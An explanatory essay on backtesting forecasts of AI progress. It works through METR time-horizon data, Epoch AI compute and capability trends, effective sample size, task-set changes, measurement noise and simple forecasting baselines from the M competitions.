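# Short backtests as evidence for forecasts of AI progress

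## What is a backtest, and what do forecasts of AI progress extrapolate?

A backtest is a test of a forecasting method on past data. The tester hides the most recent data, applies the method to the rest, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Investors test trading rules this way, and economists test models of inflation. Researchers can also backtest most forecasts of AI progress, because those forecasts extend a trend. A researcher fits a curve to the growth of some quantity from one AI model to the next, then continues the curve into future years. The quantity may be the amount of computation used in training, a score on a set of test problems, or the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

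Forecasts of AI progress matter for decisions about safeguards. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. For these developers, a forecast of when a capability will arrive also indicates when the safeguards must be ready.

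### A backtest, step by step

The numbers for a small example come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its best-known measure is the task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. It also gives estimates for four later models, each of which had the longest time horizon when it was released: 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These five points are only an illustration, as METR has measured many more models and has since corrected a fitting mistake that shifted its estimates.

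The forecasting method here is deliberately crude. It assumes that the average growth rate from GPT-4 to the newest record will continue.

The tester first chooses a forecast origin, the date at which the forecaster's data end. Suppose it is 24 February 2025, the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The tester then fits a trend to the data up to that date. The horizon grew from 3.5 to 60 minutes in 713 days, a factor of 17.1 or about 4.1 doublings, so its doubling time was about 174 days. The lead time is the time from the origin to the date being forecast, which is 51 days for o3, the next record. At one doubling per 174 days, the forecast for o3 is 60 × 2^(51/174), or about 74 minutes. METR's estimate for o3 is 121 minutes, so the forecast was 47 minutes too low. The tester then moves the origin to o3's release date, adds o3 to the data, and repeats the procedure until the data run out.

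| Forecast origin | Newest record at the origin | Fitted doubling time | Lead time | Forecast for the next record | METR's estimate | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 days | 51 days | 74 min | 121 min (o3) | 47 min |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 149 days | 113 days | 204 min | 214 min (GPT-5) | 10 min |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 148 days | 109 days | 357 min | 320 min (Opus 4.5) | 37 min |

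Forecasters call a backtest repeated from successive origins a rolling-origin test. According to *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), they repeat it because a single origin may fall beside an outlier or a sudden shift in level, which alone can let a poor method beat a better one. Rolling the origin gives fewer error measurements at long lead times than at short ones. In one of Svetunkov's layouts, a series of 25 observations with eight origins produces eight errors at one step ahead, seven at two steps and six at three.

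The last column of the table holds the absolute error, the size of the miss regardless of its direction. Two common ways of condensing a column like this into one number are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). With $y_i$ for the outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

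For errors of 47, 10 and 37 minutes, the MAE is 94/3, or about 31 minutes. The RMSE is the square root of (2209 + 100 + 1369)/3, or about 35 minutes. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the RMSE exceeds the MAE whenever the errors differ in size.

The tester also has to decide how much past data to use. The table uses an expanding window, so every fit starts at GPT-4 and includes more data at each later origin. A sliding window has a fixed length and drops an old observation for each new one. A short window responds sooner to a real change of pace, but it responds just as quickly to flukes. For example, at the April origin, a window of the last two records contains Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out 51 days apart and differ by a factor of two. The fitted doubling time falls to 50 days and the forecast for GPT-5 rises to 572 minutes, while the actual result was 214. At the August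 origin, the same window forecasts 371 minutes for Opus 4.5, only a little worse than the expanding window's 357.

### In-sample fit, backtest and live forecast

The method draws its line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the line's in-sample error, the error on the data used to fit it, is zero. It still missed o3 by 47 minutes. In-sample fit shows how well a curve describes data already in hand, and much of the case for particular curves in AI forecasting rests on it. METR, for example, defends its exponential trend on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by noting that the trend fits the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve does.

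A backtest is a harder test because the outcome is not used in the fit. But the tester already knows the outcome, and hindsight can affect the forecast in ways that are easy to miss. Nobody could have made the first forecast in the table on 24 February 2025, because METR introduced the measure only in March of that year. METR's original estimates for the two models, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed from the ones used here. The example also uses o3's actual release date, which a forecaster in February would have had to guess.

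A live forecast avoids all of this, because the forecaster publishes it before the outcome exists. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits one. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The drawback of a live forecast is that the forecaster has to wait for the outcome, which in this case was eleven and a half months away.

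### The series that forecasters extend

The longest record is of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train an AI model. The main database, *Data on AI Models* from the research group Epoch AI, held more than 3,000 models in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010 for "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used or expensive. It counts a model as frontier only if its compute ranked in the top ten when it was released. For frontier language models, it estimates growth by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

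Benchmark scores are the most familiar series and the shortest. A benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring AI models, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. The series can hardly start before the benchmark is published, and it stops being informative once the best models approach a perfect score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) say in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this often happens within several months. Their collection had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, an average of about 35 models per benchmark, including models behind the frontier. A series can even be too short to show whether progress changed pace in the past. When Epoch AI looked for such a change after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it found that one benchmark, WeirdML V2, had only about a year of earlier scores.

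Ho and colleagues' remedy was to stitch many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each AI model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The score then follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

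A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once, so two models that never took the same test can share a scale if other models and benchmarks link them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to a growing dataset. Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores and all models released before 2023, because data from that period are too sparse. The frontier consists only of models that set a record at release. The latest is Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026, up from the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

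METR's series rests on a single collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the others it relies on estimates. It then gives an AI model software for using tools, has it attempt each task several times, and fits the same S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

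$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured in human time, and the AI model usually spends much less time on them. The 50% is an average over tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

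The series starts with GPT-2, released in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues began with 12 frontier models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 26 AI models and 228 tasks. Not all 26 were at the frontier when they were released, so the frontier trend is based on perhaps 15 to 20 models. The last addition to METR's page, in May 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned at the time that values above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks.

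### Log scales and doubling times

Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is 9,600 times GPT-2's two seconds. On an ordinary axis tall enough for Opus 4.5, every model released before 2024 would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year therefore rises in a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend.

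The slope of that line translates into a doubling time. If a quantity grows from $y_1$ to $y_2$ over a period $\Delta t$, its doubling time is

$$T = \Delta t \cdot \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(y_2/y_1)}$$

Training compute grows 4.4 times in 12 months, so its doubling time is 12 × 0.693/1.482, or 5.6 months. Researchers with more than two points regress the logarithm on the release date, so that every model influences the slope. Kwa and colleagues used this method to estimate a doubling time of 207 days for the time horizon, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the larger set of tasks that it adopted in January 2026, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

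The choice of scale also changes which errors look large. In the table above, the forecasts for o3 and Opus 4.5 missed by similar amounts, 47 and 37 minutes. But o3's horizon was 1.6 times its forecast, while the forecast for Opus 4.5 was only 1.1 times its actual horizon. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the ratio is usually the fairer measure, because otherwise the newest and largest values dominate the average.

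Not every series needs a log axis. Benchmark scores cannot pass 100%, so forecasters tend to fit S-shaped curves to them. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale rises roughly in a straight line without a log transform, by about 0.55 units a year at the frontier, and that it closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. But equal distances on METR's log axis may not be equally hard to cover. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

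### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Kwa and colleagues extended a trend line based on six years of data and forecast a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, three to six years ahead. Ho and colleagues extrapolated three years, to October 2028, and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The index that grew out of their work covers less than four years. METR's series covers seven years, and Epoch AI's trend for the compute of frontier language models covers about the same. Only the compute record for notable models is much longer.

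The statistical software company SAS (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, holding out the most recent fifth of a series for testing, and at least enough to cover how far ahead one wants to forecast. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, a fifth is about nine months. Scoring a three-year forecast by December 2026 would require making it with data from no later than December 2023. At that point the index covered a single year, and METR's frontier series consisted of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4.

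## How much independent evidence do a few years of AI data contain?

The record has grown since 2023. By mid-2026 METR's data covered 26 AI models, and a tester who refits the trend every month can produce dozens of forecast errors from them. These errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors would, because they have several causes in common. The forecasts cover many of the same months, the AI models build on earlier ones, METR tests them on the same tasks, and few other groups measure anything comparable.

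### Effective sample size

Suppose a tester averages $n$ forecast errors to find out whether a method tends to forecast too high or too low. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If they are correlated, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between two errors $k$ places apart, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

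The effective sample size is the number of independent errors whose average would be equally uncertain, which is $n$ divided by the bracket. In the simplest case the correlation fades geometrically: it is $\rho$ between neighbours, $\rho^2$ between errors two places apart, and so on. For a long series the bracket then approaches $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, and the effective sample size becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

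Take the distances of 26 successive AI models from a fitted trend, and suppose that the correlation between neighbours is 0.7, so that a model above the trend usually precedes another one above it. The rule gives 26 × 0.3/1.7, or about 4.6 independent observations. The average of the 26 distances is then 2.4 times as uncertain as it would be if they were independent. (The full sum for a series this short gives 5.1.)

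The 0.7 is an illustrative value, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Correlation between neighbours | Independent observations in 26 AI models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 |

The same 26 models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. An estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14, and correlations within one standard error of it give effective sample sizes from 2.3 to 7.3.

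### Overlapping forecast windows

A one-year forecast made in January overlaps by eleven months with one made in February. If progress speeds up in June, both forecasts miss for the same reason.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose each month brings an independent surprise, and the error of a forecast $h$ months ahead is the sum of $h$ surprises. Two forecasts made $k$ months apart share $h-k$ of them, so their errors have a correlation of $1-k/h$. For one-year forecasts, the correlation is 0.92 when they are made one month apart, 0.08 at eleven months, and zero at twelve. In general, errors of forecasts $h$ steps ahead are correlated up to $h-1$ steps apart, even for the best possible method, so tests that compare two forecasts have to correct for this.

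With these correlations, the bracket in the variance formula is roughly $h$, so the effective sample size is roughly $n/h$. For 24 monthly forecasts, each one year ahead, the exact figure is 2.4. Weekly forecasts made over the same two years would yield 104 errors, but still only about 2.4 independent observations. Squared errors are less correlated than the errors themselves, so averaging them gives a slightly larger effective sample size, about 3.4 for the 24 monthly forecasts if the surprises follow a normal distribution.

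Counting only windows that do not overlap is cruder but harder to get wrong. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in early 2019. If the first four years are used for fitting, the first forecast starts in early 2023. Three one-year forecasts have then come due, starting in early 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the next will come due in early 2027. Kwa and colleagues needed a lead time of at least three years for their forecast of a one-month time horizon, and only one three-year forecast has come due.

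The first of these forecasts would also rest on little data, since the only frontier models in METR's series before 2023 are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A January 2026 METR note on the limitations of its measure, by one of the original paper's main authors, argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's time horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3, because the slope of the whole trend stays similar. That is reasonable for a trend that runs to 2025, but an early backtest is more sensitive to GPT-2's value. Suppose the forecast starts at GPT-4's release in March 2023, with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, and continues the average growth since GPT-2. The forecast for a year later is about 15 minutes if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds, and about 10 minutes if it was 3 seconds.

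### Records that build on one another

Windows that do not overlap in time can still share data. In the small backtest of the previous section, every fit started from GPT-4, so an error in GPT-4's measurement affects every forecast. Replacing METR's newer estimate for GPT-4, 3.5 minutes, with its original one, 5.4 minutes, lowers all three forecasts, from 74 to 71 minutes for o3, from 204 to 192 for GPT-5 and from 357 to 338 for Claude Opus 4.5.

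An error in a later record instead causes two misses in opposite directions. If METR overestimated o3, the forecast for o3 looks too low, and the next forecast, which starts from o3, comes out too high. The tester may mistake these linked misses for ordinary scatter. The negative correlation this creates between neighbouring forecast errors partly offsets the positive correlation from a shared growth rate, so real data are unlikely to show a neat value such as 0.7.

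The list of records also depends on which models are measured. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. When the true record holder is missing, a backtest compares the forecast with an older, weaker model, so a correct forecast looks too high. Random error in the estimates has the opposite effect, because a model is more likely to enter the list if its estimate happens to be high.

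### The same tasks for every model

METR runs each AI model about six times on each task, which gives well over a thousand results per model, but many of them are near-duplicates. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent, a model would succeed on all its runs or fail on all of them in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. If the correlation between two runs were 0.5, six runs would carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The tasks aren't fully independent either, since the 228 tasks fall into 79 families of related ones.

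Estimates for different AI models are also correlated because the models attempt the same tasks. A task with a faulty scoring function, or one that happens to suit language models, shifts the estimate of every model that attempts it. This correlation does not fade as release dates get further apart, since GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are scored on the same tasks. If every pair of $n$ observations has the same correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. For 26 models and a correlation of 0.7, that is only about 1.41, and adding more models could not raise it above $1/\rho$, or about 1.43.

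How much a shared error hurts a backtest depends on what the tester is scoring. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor cancels out when models are compared, so it has little effect on a backtest of growth in METR's series. Similarly, according to the METR note, error bars on comparisons between models are somewhat narrower than those on single models. But the forecasts usually matter because people read the series as a sign of AI capability more widely, and 26 models tested on one set of tasks provide close to a single observation of that.

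### One measuring body

Almost no other organisation has a record comparable to METR's against which to check its numbers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public measurements of 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results it counted, 52 (73%) came from METR's current time horizon programme. Costa measured this concentration by summing the squares of each source's share of the results, which gave 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so although 16 sources contributed at least one result, the record is about as concentrated as one with fewer than two equally large sources. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible, but he objects that there is no second long-running programme from which anyone could estimate METR's own bias.

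Two websites can report the same measurement. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its values directly from METR's analysis, so a forecast that matches both pages has passed only one test.

The audit also matters for methods that predict capability from training compute. Such a method needs AI models for which both quantities are known, and Costa found seven. Of the 62 systems, 43 had estimates of training compute and 26 had time horizons, but the two groups hardly overlapped. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models (those with private weights), including every one from 2026 in the sample, because their developers had not disclosed enough. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. METR had measured a few open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, on its first set of tasks, but Costa used only results from the current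 set.

A backtest that holds out the three newest of seven points fits its line to the other four. Its errors would also be measured on an unrepresentative group of models, because the models missing from the data are mostly recent closed ones, which set the frontier.

### A new set of tasks in mid-series

In January 2026 METR updated the tasks it uses to estimate models' time horizons. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different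 spread of difficulty, and so produce a slightly different trend.

Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of seven models' time horizons on the old and new tasks. If the new tasks had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage, the slope would be 1. It was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so two models that differ by a factor of ten on the old tasks differ by a factor of about sixteen on the new ones. The interval is wide, and the regression does not account for error in the old estimates. But METR's own doubling times moved in the same direction by a similar amount.

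Repeating the small example from the previous section with METR's old estimates for the same five models shows the effect on a backtest. The table compares three versions: old data throughout, new data throughout, and forecasts from old data scored against new outcomes.

| Record to forecast | Absolute error, old tasks throughout | Absolute error, new tasks throughout | Absolute error, old forecast against new outcome |
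|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28 min | 47 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5 | 5 min | 10 min | 71 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83 min | 37 min | 114 min |
| Mean absolute error | 39 min | 31 min | 80 min |

Every column uses the same method and models. When the forecast and the outcome use the same tasks, the method misses by 31 or 39 minutes on average and has its largest error on o3 or Opus 4.5, depending on the task set. When the tasks change between forecast and outcome, the average error doubles. A forecaster who published in 2025 and checked the result in 2026 would be comparing results on different tasks, and could easily conclude that AI progress had accelerated when part of the gap came from the new tasks.

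METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because running them would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Its trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates with new ones. Its doubling time, 196 days, matches that of the old trend, so combining the estimates does not visibly distort the result over the whole period. But in a backtest that forecasts from an early date, the old estimates make up most of the data.

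The software that runs the tests also changed. On identical tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's estimate from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to chance. On the new tasks, the old and new software gave almost the same results for the three models METR compared.

### Noise in the outcomes

A backtest treats the measured outcome as the truth. For time horizons, the outcome is itself an estimate, and its error bars have usually extended from half the estimate to about twice it, according to the METR note. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, but according to the note the true value could be 3.5 hours or 6.5.

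Even a forecaster who knew every model's true time horizon in advance would miss METR's estimates by a factor of about 1.3 on average, if the error bars are 95% intervals and the errors are independent. Two methods that differ by less than that are hard to tell apart. In the small backtest, the forecasts were 74 minutes for o3 (METR's interval is 74 to 201), 204 for GPT-5 (117 to 480) and 357 for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). Measurement error in the outcomes alone could explain all three misses, though the o3 forecast is at the very bottom of METR's interval.

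Some of the noise comes from the human completion times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

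This is good for a backtest of growth rates but worse for forecasts of when AI models will reach a fixed threshold, such as Kwa and colleagues' working month of 167 hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling moves the date by about five months. The growth rate would also be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. According to the METR note, most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

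### Minutes and difficulty

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the time horizons with a flexible curve instead. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. To check the result, they fitted the curve on some task families and predicted successes on the others. On all twelve measures, their point estimates were more accurate than those from the METR-style version they used for comparison. Most of the gain came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

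In that flat region, a small improvement in an AI model produces a large jump in minutes. GPT-4 and its successors passed through it in 2023 and 2024, and any backtest on METR's series must place its early forecast origins in those years. A method could get those years wrong because of the shape of the scale, or get them right by luck, and neither result would be much evidence about its forecasts at time horizons of ten or twenty hours.

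Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's trend. They also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. A tester can therefore still use METR's series as a scale of ability, on which equal distances are more nearly comparable. The finding does cast doubt on the labels in minutes, and so on any forecast that names a duration. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than today's.

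### The ceiling

A time horizon is hard to measure once an AI model succeeds at most of the tasks, and METR was already short of long tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from that December by the user shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved that year. One or two extra successes there could raise a model's estimated time horizon considerably. The post also argued that METR's formula almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves produced the same trend, and shash42 moved towards that view. METR's enlarged set reduced the shortage of long tasks but did not end it, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

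Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted even that set. According to Cotra, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 10 hours and 60 hours both fall inside that interval, so a tester could not use this outcome to tell which was better. If a tester drops such outcomes because they are unreliable, the backtest loses the most recent and most capable models, and a method that underestimates fast progress gets a better score than it deserves.

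*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In January 2026, METR had announced that it was working on evaluations for very strong models. If METR changes its tasks again, anyone scoring older forecasts against the new results will have to link the two sets of tasks through AI models measured on both. For the previous switch, Costa calculated that a test with seven shared models had an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared models.

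## Which simple forecasts must a method beat?

In the small backtest in the first section, a forecast that assumed a constant growth rate missed METR's estimates by 31 minutes on average. To judge that error, we need to know how far simpler forecasts, called baselines, would have missed the same three outcomes. A method that can't beat its baselines may still be sound, but its backtest gives no reason to prefer it to them.

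### Four baselines

Suppose a series has values $y_1,\dots,y_T$ at equal intervals, and the forecaster wants the value $h$ steps after the last one. The simplest baseline is no change:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T$$

A forecast that repeats the last value is hard to beat for exchange rates and share prices. For seasonal data such as sales, forecasters often use Naïve 2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back.

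Constant drift adds the average past step for every step ahead:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T+h\cdot\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})=y_T+h\cdot\frac{y_T-y_1}{T-1}$$

The values in between cancel, so only the first and last observations matter. Replacing each $y$ with $\ln y$ and then undoing the logarithm gives

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T\left(\frac{y_T}{y_1}\right)^{h/(T-1)}=y_T\cdot 2^{h/D},\qquad D=(T-1)\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(y_T/y_1)}$$

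Here $D$ is the doubling time from the first section. Exponential extrapolation is therefore constant drift on a log scale. Kwa and colleagues' regression uses every point to estimate the slope, but it produces the same kind of forecast, so forecasters would call an extension of METR's line a baseline.

The damped trend assumes that growth continues but fades. It keeps running estimates of the level $\ell$ and the trend $b$, and gives recent data more weight than old data:

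$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1}),\qquad b_t=\gamma(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\gamma)\,\phi b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_T$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how fast the estimates react to new data. The damping factor $\phi$ sets how fast the trend fades. The forecast is a straight line at $\phi=1$ (Holt's method) and flat at $\phi=0$ (simple exponential smoothing). For values in between, total forecast growth cannot exceed $\phi/(1-\phi)$ steps at the current rate, or nine steps if $\phi$ is 0.9. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, attribute some of the method's success to this flexibility. When they fitted it to the series from a large forecasting competition, the best parameters gave a true damped trend only about 43% of the time, and a simpler special case otherwise.

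The last baseline is an equal-weight average of $K$ simple forecasts. If one forecast is 20 too high and another 10 too low, their average is only 5 too high. With $e_k$ for the error of forecast $k$,

$$\left|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\right|\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|e_k|$$

so the average never misses by more than its members do on average, and it can beat the best of them when their errors have opposite signs.

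The table shows the results of all four baselines on the small backtest. The damped forecast starts from the newest record and shrinks the growth rate by 10% a month, an arbitrary choice. The last row averages the logarithms of the other three forecasts.

| Baseline | o3 (121 min) | GPT-5 (214 min) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 min) | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
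| No change | 60 | 121 | 214 | 87 min | 0.81 |
| Constant growth | 74 | 204 | 357 | 31 min | 0.31 |
| Damped growth | 72 | 183 | 320 | 27 min | 0.33 |
| Average of the three | 68 | 165 | 290 | 44 min | 0.45 |

The no-change forecast does badly because every outcome is a new record, which makes it always too low. The average of the three forecasts does worse than two of them do alone, because all three were too low for both o3 and GPT-5 and their errors didn't cancel. Damped growth has a smaller error than constant growth when measured in minutes but a larger one when measured in doublings. Neither difference means much given the size of METR's error bars.

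### Scaled error

An error in minutes can't be compared with an error in FLOP or percentage points. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units. It divides the method's average error by the average step in the data used for fitting, which is how far a one-step no-change forecast would have missed there:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

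At the August 2025 origin, the records in the small backtest were 3.5, 60, 121 and 214 minutes. The steps between them were 56.5, 61 and 93 minutes, or 70.2 on average. Constant growth missed Opus 4.5 by 37 minutes, so its scaled error is 37/70.2, or 0.53. A value below 1 means the method missed by less than the average past step.

Dividing a forecast's error by the average step between earlier records is misleading when a series grows fast. The no-change forecast missed Opus 4.5 by 106 minutes, a scaled error of 1.5, because the earlier steps come from a time when time horizons were shorter. Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem here, because the records are unevenly spaced. The first gap lasted almost two years and covered 4.1 doublings, which raises the average step to 2.0 doublings. The no-change forecast then has a scaled error of only 0.29, which makes it look excellent. For AI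 trends, it is safer to divide by a baseline's error on the same outcomes. Measured this way, the constant-growth forecast had 36% of the no-change forecast's error in minutes and 39% in doublings.

### The M competitions

Most of the evidence comparing simple and complex forecasts comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run since 1982. The competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 paper, in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods were at least as accurate as ARIMA models, a more complex family that describes a series through its correlations with its own past. Many statisticians did not believe the result. One objection was that a single person had run all the methods, so in the first competition experts ran their own methods.

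| Competition | Results published | Series | Entrants | Lead time | Complex against simple methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | 24 methods | up to 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years | complex methods not reliably better |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | 16 methods, including 5 human forecasters | about a year | similar to M1 |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | 24 methods | up to 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years | a simple method among the best |
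| M4 | 2018–2020 | 100,000 | 61 methods | from 48 hours to 6 years | 16 methods beat an average of simple ones |
| M5 | 2020–2022 | 42,840 | 5,507 teams | 28 days | 7.5% of teams beat the best baseline |
| M6 | 2022–2024 | 100 | 163 teams over the full year | 4 weeks, 12 times | 23.3% of those teams beat the baseline |

The first competition, M1, included company, industry, national and population data. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) report in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* that the ARIMA procedure took its expert more than an hour per series, so the organisers allowed its use on a subset of 111 series. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that simple methods were more accurate than ARIMA in the 1979 study, in M1 and in M2. The M1 organisers also found that the ranking of methods changed with the error measure and the lead time, and that averaging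 the forecasts of several methods usually gave more accurate results than the individual methods did.

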